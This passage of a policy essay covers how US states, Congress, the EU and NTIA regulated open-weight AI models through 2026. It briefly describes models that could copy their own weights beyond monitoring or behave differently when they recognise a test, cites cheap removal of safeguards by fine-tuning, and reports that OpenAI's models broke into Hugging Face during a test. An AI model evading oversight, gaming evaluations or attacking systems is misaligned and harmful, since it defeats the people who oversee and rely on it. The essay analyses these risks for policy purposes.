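Dropping the shutdown duty helped open developers much less, since the final SB 1047 had already exempted copies outside their control. It mostly relieved developers of having to prepare for a misaligned model. SB 53 does require large developers to explain how they manage the risks of using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, but a company could answer honestly and still be managing those risks inadequately.

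By dropping compulsory audits, SB 53 saved developers money and addressed Anthropic's fear that the state would use audits to dictate safety methods. It also gave developers longer to report incidents, as Anthropic had asked in 2024. These changes had little to do with protecting open models, and they made it harder for outsiders to check what a few powerful companies were doing. SB 53 also left out identity checks for cloud customers. This protected the customers' privacy but gave up a way to detect misuse.

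Later state laws kept the duties that open and closed developers had least reason to disagree about. Writing a safety framework is about as much work for an open developer as for a closed one, and it doesn't require either to control copies of a model on other people's computers.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. It first covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the final version in March 2026. The amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and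 $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The revenue threshold protects universities and young companies from the most demanding duties even if they train an expensive model. Revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a well-funded startup with few customers could publish weights as easy to misuse as a large company's. New York accepted this gap but kept other rules stricter than California's. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, the same number of hours as in SB 1047. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules, so the law may become stricter after it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

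Illinois brought back audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, becoming the first state to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. They apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026), so they should not burden small open-source projects.

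The auditors will check whether a company complies with its own framework, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. This could catch a company that skips tests it promised, but it is less useful against a company that promises very little. SB 1047's auditors would have had more to examine, because the bill would also have required developers to take reasonable care.

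Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers estimate California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market. Few frontier developers will want to avoid all three states. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, therefore describes the three states' laws as a de facto national standard.

### Can Washington override the state laws?

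OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 partly on the grounds that a patchwork of state laws would be hard to comply with. That objection applies less to these three laws, because they are similar and put most of their duties on very large companies. Congress could still replace them through preemption, since a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws.

Republicans tried to block state AI laws through the annual defence bill in late 2025, but dropped the attempt after opposition from both parties. On 11 December President Trump instead signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

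The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy and civil liberties advocacy group, answered that a president cannot repeal state laws. It made the same objection in July, when the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override some state AI rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these federal moves is a statute. But legal pressure can affect state laws without a ruling. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were in court challenging Colorado's AI law, which dealt mainly with discrimination, when the state replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026.

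The most serious proposal in Congress comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June 2026 draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the state frontier AI laws, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not override them. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, told the paper that the draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling".

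Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption clause before introducing their bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. The bill would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, independent audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets, although the word "new" could be read to spare existing laws. States could still protect children and regulate how businesses use AI.

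The narrower clause won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had criticised the June draft. But in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, still objected to preemption and complained that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. A federal law that replaced the state reporting rules without such a channel could make it easier for companies to hide problems.

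On 19 November Trahan proposed making the federal law a floor instead of a ceiling, so that more protective state laws would stand. For example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline if the federal deadline were longer. Comparing whole laws would be harder, because someone would have to decide whether a law with tougher audits was more protective than one with tougher penalties.

*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. That improves the chances of a federal minimum standard, but Trump could veto it. As of early December 2026, the FRONTIER Act had not become law, and SB 53 remained in force.

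## How did the EU decide which open models to exempt?

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, excuses the developers of many open models from some paperwork, while California's SB 53 gives open-weight models no special treatment. The developers of the most capable open models still have the same duties under the Act as OpenAI or Anthropic. This compromise came out of a fight in late 2023 over whether the Act should regulate general-purpose models at all.

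### The fight over foundation models

The Act that the European Commission proposed in 2021 would regulate uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added duties for the developers of the underlying models, then usually called foundation models. Its June 2023 text applied these duties to open-source models too. Parliament then had to agree on a final text with the member states' governments.

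In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct instead. Agence Europe reported that developers would publish data sheets on their models, the results of bias studies and the intended uses. Euractiv (2023) reported that there would be no penalties at first. The three governments argued that the risks "lie in the application of AI systems" (quoted in TechInformed). Ng and Howard made much the same argument in California the following year.

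The European startups Mistral, in Paris, and Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, had lobbied for this position. Both built foundation models and would have had to pay for compliance. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and held shares in it, warned that the Act could kill the company. The startups' supporters appealed to sovereignty, arguing that young European firms, unlike American giants, could not afford heavy rules, so Europe would end up depending on foreign models. This was an argument about concentration of power, although it came from companies that stood to gain.

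Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting in November over the issue. Later that month a group of AI experts warned the German government that an Act that did not cover foundation models would be a historic failure. Supporters of binding rules pointed out that a small firm building a medical chatbot on someone else's model can neither see how the developer trained the model nor repair its defects. If the law regulated only uses, the duties would fall on that firm instead of the developer.

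The two sides reached a deal on 8 December, after three days of talks. All developers of general-purpose models would have transparency duties, though open-source developers would be exempt from some of them. Only developers of the most powerful models would also have safety duties. The three governments kept their codes, but as a way to comply with binding rules rather than as a substitute for them. Mistral released its latest open model the same day.

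### Mistral's deal with Microsoft

On 26 February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership in which Microsoft would invest €15 million and offer Mistral's new flagship model, Mistral Large, to its cloud customers. Mistral did not publish the model's weights. The member states had approved the Act about three weeks earlier, and Parliament had not yet held its final vote.

Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act, said the talk of European champions had been a front for lobbying by American technology companies. The deal alone is weak evidence for that, because the investment was small relative to Mistral's recent valuation of about €2 billion, and the company went on publishing open models.

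It weakened the sovereignty argument more. Mistral, Europe's most prominent model developer, still needed an American company's computing power and customers, and lighter regulation would not have changed that. The open-source exemption did not cover Mistral Large either, because the model was closed.

### What counts as open source?

The Act's rules for models are in Articles 51 to 55. The European Commission explains how it interprets them in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which do not bind the courts but are the basis for the Commission's enforcement. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

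| Duty | Closed model | Exempt open model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if the developer is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

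The first two columns cover models outside the systemic-risk category, which is reserved for the most capable models. The EU based the exemption on the assumption that a developer who publishes a model has already disclosed much of what the documents would contain. That assumption fails for copyright because a model's weights reveal little about its training data, so developers of open models still have the last two transparency duties.

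To qualify, a developer must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model for free. It must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. A model does not qualify if its licence allows only research or requires large users to get separate permission. Llama does not qualify, although Meta calls it open source, because its licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission. Developers may still prohibit some dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate and do not unfairly target particular groups.

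The Commission also looks at how the developer makes money. A developer can sell optional support or a premium version and keep the exemption. It loses the exemption if it charges businesses for a model that academics get free, or if it offers the model only on a website that carries paid advertising. It also generally loses the exemption if it demands users' personal data in return for access, unless it processes the data solely for security.

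The French open-source consultancy inno3 complained that the Act invites "open washing", in which companies call a model open while restricting its use. The licence test deals with much of this. But inno3 also objected that developers can qualify for the exemption without releasing their training data, which outsiders would need to reproduce the model. The guidelines still do not require developers to release this data.

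### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will.

Publishing the weights of such a model may make its documentation less necessary, but it does not make the model less able to help with a cyberattack. The negotiators therefore had no comparable reason to waive the safety duties. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* tells developers that the exemptions "are not blank cheques". (The foundation supports open-source projects, many of them used by its corporate members.)

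A developer can try to show that its model is less capable than expected from the compute used to train it. Safeguards do not take a model out of the category, because the Commission counts them as ways to reduce the risk, not as proof that there is none. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

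The threshold has become less suitable as developers have spent more on training. The experts who drafted the safety part of the EU's Code of Practice assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have safety duties. In a statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, they warned that the 10²⁵ threshold might soon no longer identify the right models.

The threshold of 10²⁵ operations can also miss capable models. Suppose a company trains a large model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and distils it into a smaller one with 5 × 10²⁴. The smaller model's total must include compute used to generate non-public training examples, but not the compute used to train the large model, so it may still stay under the threshold. If the smaller model is nearly as capable as the large one, the Commission would have to notice this and designate it.

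### When does someone who modifies a model become responsible for it?

The Act defines a model's provider as whoever develops it and puts it on the market. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

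In the earlier example, a company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and publishes it, so the EU's one-third threshold is about 6.7 × 10²⁵. The startup that fine-tuned the model used 5 × 10²³ operations, or 0.25% of the original compute, so it is not a provider. If it had used 4 × 10²⁵, it would have been a developer under SB 1047 but still not a provider in the EU.

The EU test is stricter than SB 1047's for small models. Someone who modifies a model trained with 6 × 10²³ operations becomes a provider once the modification uses 2 × 10²³, far below anything SB 1047 covered. However, they only have to document their own changes and new training data. Someone who reaches the threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the full safety duties. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that these duties apply immediately, even if the original developer has until August 2027 to comply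 because its model is older.

If the modifier doesn't know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a systemic-risk model that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, one-twentieth of the figure in the example. The modifier who used 4 × 10²⁵ operations would then count as a provider. A developer that doesn't disclose its compute can therefore create legal duties for the people who build on its model.

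The one-third test works reasonably well for deciding who should write the documentation, but it is a poor guide to misuse, because removing a model's safeguards takes far less than a third of the compute used to train it. The Commission reasons that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the risks. This suggests that the developer should foresee the effects of small modifications, which is close to what Meta objected to in California. However, the Act punishes breaches with fines and does not make developers pay victims' damages.

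### How can a developer manage risks after release?

The safety duties last as long as the model is on the market, even though the developer of an open model can't monitor its users or update their copies after release. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, is meant to show developers what to do instead. Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, was one of the experts who wrote its safety chapter.

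*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks signatories to do most of their safety work before releasing a model. They may release it only if they find the risks acceptable, with a margin in case people disable the safeguards. The safeguards must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, "taking into account the model’s release and distribution strategy". Training a model to refuse dangerous requests will rarely be enough for an open release. A developer could also remove dangerous material from the training data, or offer the model through its own service first and publish the weights later. If neither makes the risk acceptable, it has to keep the weights private.

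Tse and colleagues similarly want developers of open models to act at lower levels of dangerous capability than developers of closed ones, because open developers will have fewer controls later. This standard would make some of Z.AI's own releases harder to justify, so the company had little commercial reason to endorse it.

The Code suggests that developers look for signs of misuse after a model's release in public forums, software repositories and known malware, and reward people who report flaws. This might reveal that criminals are recommending a model to each other, but not what someone does with it on a private computer. Signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. Both periods begin when the developer learns that its model was involved, and the developer of an open model may never find out.

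Open models are also hard to fix. Tse and colleagues point out that a corrected version helps only if the people running the old one choose to install it. The Code lists withdrawal and recall among the responses to an unacceptable risk, and the Commission can order a recall, but either measure would only stop further distribution.

The duties also depend on marginal risk. A developer doesn't have to follow the Code's rules on protecting models from theft if its model is less capable than one that anyone can already download. This exemption makes sense for a single model, since a thief would gain little by stealing it, but each stronger open release extends the exemption to every less capable closed model.

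Every signatory to the Code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. These cover misuse and misalignment. Concentration of power appears only in a longer list of examples that signatories should draw on when looking for other risks. The Code does not require or encourage developers to weigh the harm that keeping a model closed might do.

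Mistral reportedly committed to the Code (Özcan and colleagues), while Meta refused to sign it (PPC Land, July 2025), complaining of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the Act. A company that refuses must still show the Commission in some other way that it meets its duties, and it can expect more requests for information.

### Do the rules reach Chinese models?

The Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Uploading the weights to a public site where Europeans can download them counts as putting the model on the market, and the provider is the company that uploads them, not the site that hosts them. A Chinese developer therefore has the same duties as Mistral. The developer doesn't need a representative in the EU if its model qualifies for the exemption.

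Some of these models have stayed below the compute threshold despite being highly capable. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token. By the usual formula, that took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek then built its R1 reasoning model on V3 with comparatively little further training, and published it in January 2025 under a permissive licence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes R1's performance as comparable to that of leading closed models. R1 still did not trigger the presumption of systemic risk, although the older Llama 3.1 405B did, having taken more than eleven times as much compute.

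A developer can avoid the Act by clearly excluding the EU in its licence, as the Chinese company Tencent has done with some of its Hunyuan models. If a firm builds such a model into a product and sells it in Europe anyway, the Commission treats that firm as the model's provider, so it would have to document a model it did not train.

No Chinese company was among the Code's first signatories in August 2025. The Commission can fine a Chinese developer, but it could have difficulty collecting the money if the developer has no office or assets in Europe. An exempt developer also doesn't have to name someone in Europe for officials to contact.

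### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now demand information, test models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million, so it is proportionately much heavier for a small open-source developer than for Meta.

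Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's model evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face just weeks earlier. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, Gao (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The Commission has since opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and firms that build on other companies' models. Uuk (2026) wrote in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October the Commission was being criticised for the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

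As of early December 2026 the Commission had not announced a fine against the developer of an open-weight model. Many of the best-known open models, including R1 and Llama 3.1, do not have to comply until 2 August 2027 because their developers put them on the market before August 2025.

New labelling rules that took effect in August 2026 also require AI-generated images, video and audio to carry machine-readable marks, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Tse and colleagues warn that people who run a model's weights themselves can leave out or remove the marks, so the rules will be hard to enforce for open models.

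In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules for certain high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products until August 2028. The package left the open-source exemption unchanged, as the official text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page shows. France, Germany and Italy had wanted the EU to regulate the uses of AI and leave the models to voluntary codes, but for now the rules for models are enforceable and many of the rules for uses are not.

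## Why did Washington leave open weights unrestricted from 2023 to 2025?

Between 2023 and 2025, the US federal government considered three times what to do about open-weight models, and each time it left developers free to publish them. In July 2024, officials thought the evidence of danger was too weak to justify restrictions. In January 2025, they wrote export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. By July 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had published R1, the White House was promoting American open models as a way to compete with China.

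### What the government asked, and what it heard

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which among other things ordered a study of open-weight models. The job went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on communications and technology. The order concerned "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security or public health. Its examples were models that helped non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automated powerful cyberattacks, or evaded human control through deception.

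NTIA received 332 comments. Meta (2024) argued that other countries would be eager to fill the gap left by restrictions. It compared such restrictions to American export controls on encryption in web browsers, many of which the government later reversed. But Meta had itself withheld the weights of Audiobox, an audio generator, partly because people might use it to impersonate others. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), whose parent think tank takes money from technology companies, also cited encryption and predicted that restrictions would fail to reduce the risks.

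Other supporters of openness cared more about competition. The Open Technology Institute (2024), part of the think tank New America, saw open models as a counterweight to the power of a few companies. In their *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024), the Center for Democracy & Technology and other groups asked the government to focus on marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add beyond that of closed ones. For example, the marginal risk of disinformation from open models depends on how easily a propagandist could produce it with a closed one.

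OpenAI (2024) described how a developer that publishes a model's weights loses the ability to cut off malicious users. It had recently worked with Microsoft to shut down state-backed hackers who were using its models, and it could not have done so if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware. OpenAI wanted developers to assess any model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to create, whether open or closed, and to test what a malicious user could achieve by fine-tuning it, but it did not ask for a ban on open weights.

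The main argument about misalignment came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI (2024), a nonprofit that works on keeping AI under human control. MIRI worried about future models that could copy their own weights somewhere nobody could monitor them. A large developer might eventually learn to contain such a model, but if it published the weights, many smaller and less careful groups would be running the model too. Tests before release might not help much, because a model that recognised a test could behave differently during it. Anyone with the weights could also later train the model to do things it couldn't do before.

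### How NTIA applied marginal risk

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) advised the government to monitor open models and not to restrict them yet. It counted a risk only if it was greater than the risk from all of these:

- comparable closed models;
- smaller AI models and other technology, such as search engines;
- open models that developers had already published.

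The last comparison matters because a restriction can only affect future releases, so it is worth having only if those releases would be more dangerous than what is already available. NTIA added that the existence of unsafe models did not make it wise to publish another that was equally unsafe.

On weapons of mass destruction, NTIA concluded that no existing model, open or closed, helped people more than the internet already did. It was less sure about cyberattacks, where open models could help defenders as well as attackers. It also cited researchers who had removed the safeguards from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. One biological example was more worrying. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pointed out that within a month of the release of Evo, an open model that works with DNA, someone had fine-tuned it on data about a class of viruses that infect humans. (These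 particular viruses are not known to cause disease, but the episode showed how quickly others can add abilities that a developer left out.)

The clearest marginal risk NTIA found was from AI-generated sexual images of children and non-consenting adults. Open models had made such images much easier to produce, but the models used to make them were too small to fall within the executive order's definition. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, had 860 million parameters. Restricting large language models would therefore not have reduced this risk.

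NTIA hardly considered misalignment. Although the executive order had listed evasion of human control among the dangers, NTIA called this danger "as-yet speculative" in an endnote and said AI agents were not yet capable enough for a meaningful discussion. That was a defensible description of the agents of 2024, but it meant the government's main study of open weights never weighed the benefits of openness against MIRI's argument.

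### The benefits it counted

NTIA cited the benefits of open weights to startups and academics, which opponents of SB 1047 also stressed. Outside researchers could check developers' claims about safety, and hospitals and banks could keep their data private by running the models on their own machines. A wider variety of models would also reduce the risk that many products would rely on the same one and fail in the same way.

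NTIA was more cautious than many commenters about whether open weights would reduce concentration of power. Publishing weights would probably do little to change who could build the most advanced models, because these require so much computing power. Meta expected to spend more than $7 billion on chips in 2024, while the proposed national computing resource for researchers would have cost $2.6 billion over six years, or about a sixteenth as much per year. NTIA warned that open weights could make the market look competitive while a few companies still controlled the chips and the skilled staff. A company might also give a model away to make it the industry standard and push out rivals.

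So openness would spread power much more among the businesses that use models than among those that build them. This weakens the strongest claims that open weights would cure concentration of power, but the businesses that use models are far more numerous, and they would still benefit substantially.

### What would have changed its advice

NTIA acknowledged that waiting for evidence had a serious drawback. Because researchers mostly study models that are already public, proof that a model is too dangerous to publish might come only after its developer has published it.

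Its solution was to test the best closed models, on the assumption that open ones would match them within months or years. It called this delay the "policymaking runway" and wanted the government to measure it. Among commenters, the company Unlearn.AI estimated the runway at six months to a year, the Center for AI Policy at about a year and a half, and MIRI at roughly two years. CNAS (2024), a national security think tank, thought the gap might widen, partly because developers of closed models had begun to offer ones that were cheap and fast as well as powerful.

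NTIA wanted officials to choose indicators for each danger, set a threshold for each indicator, and decide in advance what they might do if a model crossed it. The indicators would cover a model's tested abilities, training data and number of users, as well as its size and training compute. The government would consider intervening once the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits.

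NTIA described a hypothetical in which AI made it easier to build a weapon. The appropriate response would depend on how much expertise people still needed and how easily they could get the materials. The table shows what officials would consider restricting. "Models" includes open weights and access to closed models, and "fine-tuning" means customising a closed model through its developer's service.

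| Source of materials | Average adult, or someone with a relevant bachelor's degree | Someone with a specialised master's degree | Someone with a specialised doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
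| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Nothing | Nothing |

Officials would therefore leave open weights unrestricted as long as building the weapon required a doctorate. They might restrict the weights if a master's degree was enough and the materials were lightly regulated, although they could regulate the materials more tightly instead. These were illustrations, and NTIA left the actual thresholds to experts on each danger.

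MIRI and NTIA's underlying disagreement was over the burden of proof. MIRI wanted developers to publish weights only if they were confident that this would cause no significant harm, while NTIA wanted significant evidence of risk before it would support a restriction. These rules lead to opposite decisions when there is little evidence either way, so the choice between them would matter more for later models. For most models of 2024, both rules led to the same decision, because MIRI thought existing systems were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe and accepted that opening them helped research.

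### The export rule that exempted published weights

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Much of it dealt with exports of advanced chips, but it also added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, according to BIS's official summary, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The new classification, ECCN 4E091, covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce issues interim final rule implementing its framework*, and extended to some weights produced abroad.

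The rule exempted any model whose developer had published the weights without restricting their further distribution. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that the rule also exempted closed models trained with less compute than the most advanced published model. One company's decision to publish could therefore have loosened the control for everyone else. If Meta had published a leading model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations, a rival could have exported the weights of a closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ without a licence under this control, even though that model was above the original threshold.

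BIS exempted published models on the grounds that their economic and social benefits currently outweighed the risks, according to *The open weight paradox*, an essay on LessWrong. NTIA had reached a similar conclusion six months earlier. The exemption for less advanced closed models applied the idea of marginal risk, because there is little point in keeping a model from a foreign buyer who can download a better one. Leaving published weights alone was also legally convenient, because export law already treated published technology leniently and some of NTIA's commenters had argued that the First Amendment protected the publication of weights as free speech.

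*The open weight paradox* argues that the exemptions made the control largely symbolic because they automatically excluded all the well-known open models, including Llama and DeepSeek's. But the control would not have covered most of these models even without the exemptions. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek's V3, for example, were both well below the threshold. The exemptions mattered mainly for larger models that developers might publish later.

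The criticism is valid for those future models. A company would have needed a licence to send its weights to a customer in a restricted country, but it could have posted the same weights online for everyone, including that country's army. The control still had some value, because a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a closed model will rarely publish it just to avoid a licence. The control could have stopped such a company from placing its weights in a badly protected foreign data centre, but it offered no protection against misuse of a model that its developer wanted to give away.

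No company had to comply with the Diffusion Rule's control on weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) set the compliance deadline at 15 May, 120 days after publication. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it.

### How R1 changed the argument

When NTIA wrote its report, many American open models were better than most closed models from other countries. NTIA therefore worried that China might use the American models for military purposes and to get around American chip controls. It also saw an advantage in foreign companies building on American models instead of Chinese ones. DeepSeek then published R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order.

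R1 weakened the case for restricting American weights. If a Chinese company was giving away a model comparable to the leading closed ones, withholding American weights would deny China less than before. It might also leave much of the world using Chinese models, as Meta had warned. But R1 only partly supported Meta's argument. Chinese open models had caught up while American developers were free to publish their weights, so restrictions had not caused their rise, and freedom to publish had not been enough to keep America ahead.

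The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) endorsed open models. It repeated NTIA's points about startups, private data and academic research, then argued that open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. It concluded that America needed leading open models "founded on American values". The plan left developers to decide whether to publish their models' weights.

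This surprised some observers. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the United States shared. But American companies were already benefiting from China's. At startups, much of the work with open models ran on Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models*. (The newsletter's author, Nathan Lambert, built open models at the Allen Institute for AI.)

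It is uncertain how much influence an open model gives the country that made it. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) described the plan as a possible opportunity for middle powers such as the UK. A government that runs an open American model on its own computers depends less on the United States than one that rents access to a closed model. Users can also train an open model to express different values, and NTIA had already cautioned that applications built on open weights would not necessarily uphold democratic ones.

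The danger from American weights themselves dropped out of the case for open models. NTIA had supported openness on the condition that the government watch for misuse and stay ready to restrict future releases. The Action Plan told officials to test frontier models for their ability to help with weapons and cyberattacks, but it did not make permission to publish weights depend on the results. NTIA had already set aside loss of control in 2024. Concentration of power remained a consideration, though mostly as the business problem of relying on a single supplier.

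### Did anyone build the monitoring system?

The government apparently never built the system NTIA had described. NTIA had acknowledged that the government lacked the capacity to monitor or respond to many of the risks. Less than six months later, Trump revoked the executive order, ending its requirement that developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. Those reports could have supplied some of the evidence.

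The US AI Safety Institute, a small government body, tested closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release in late 2024, under voluntary agreements. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2025 the centre published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones, which gave some idea of the gap between open and closed models. But no agency published thresholds at which officials would consider restricting open weights.

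Tests could have shown what a model was able to do, but not how people were using it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the spread and misuse of open models are hard to track. It was also unclear what officials could have done if a test had shown that a model was dangerous. NTIA suggested that they might use existing export law or ask Congress for new powers, but did not examine the legal question in detail. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI first released a similar reasoning model. Congress would have had very little time in between to pass a law restricting an American developer, and no American law could have stopped DeepSeek from publishing in China.

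## Why did open weights become a US–China dispute in 2026?

A year after the White House endorsed American open models, US officials were discussing how to stop American companies from using Chinese ones. Most of the capable open-weight models now came from China, as Hedlin (2026) noted in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, and one had come close enough to the best closed models to threaten their sales. The administration backed away from a ban after much of the technology industry objected. In October China proposed export controls of its own.

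### GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and the Hugging Face break-in

Z.ai (also called Zhipu) released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. On 16 July another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, launched Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day it overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular ranking of models for front-end web programming. It was the first Chinese model to lead that ranking, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that two broader rankings put it second and third. Moonshot admitted that it still trailed the strongest closed models.

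Kimi K3 was also much cheaper than comparable American models, as Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* pointed out. On 27 July Moonshot published the weights, so companies could run the model on their own computers or rent it from any cloud provider that offered it.

The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out during a test, became public the same month. Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI to investigate, but the closed American models they tried refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own hardware. According to Hugging Face, the model helped them analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and no sensitive data had to leave the company.

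People drew different lessons from this. Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, concluded that Chinese models were filling a gap left by American developers and that a ban would be a mistake. But he pointed out that OpenAI had turned off its models' safeguards for the test, and that anyone can remove them from an open model. He expected open models to be capable of similar attacks before long. Just Security saw the incident as a reason to test every powerful model, American or Chinese, since the failure had occurred at a leading American company.

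The incident is good evidence that crude refusals hurt defenders, but weaker evidence that defenders need open weights. The developer of a closed model could verify the identity of Hugging Face's staff and give them a less restricted model, and both OpenAI and Anthropic already had such programmes for selected security firms. But the developer decides who qualifies, and a company under attack may not have time to apply, whereas Hugging Face didn't need anyone's permission to use the weights it had downloaded.

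### The revived plans for a ban

The idea of restricting Chinese models was older than Kimi K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reported that officials had considered several measures in 2025:

- putting Chinese AI developers on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which American exports need a licence;
- publishing a security warning to discourage American companies from using their models;
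- letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches;
- using the government's powers over supply chains against Chinese open models.

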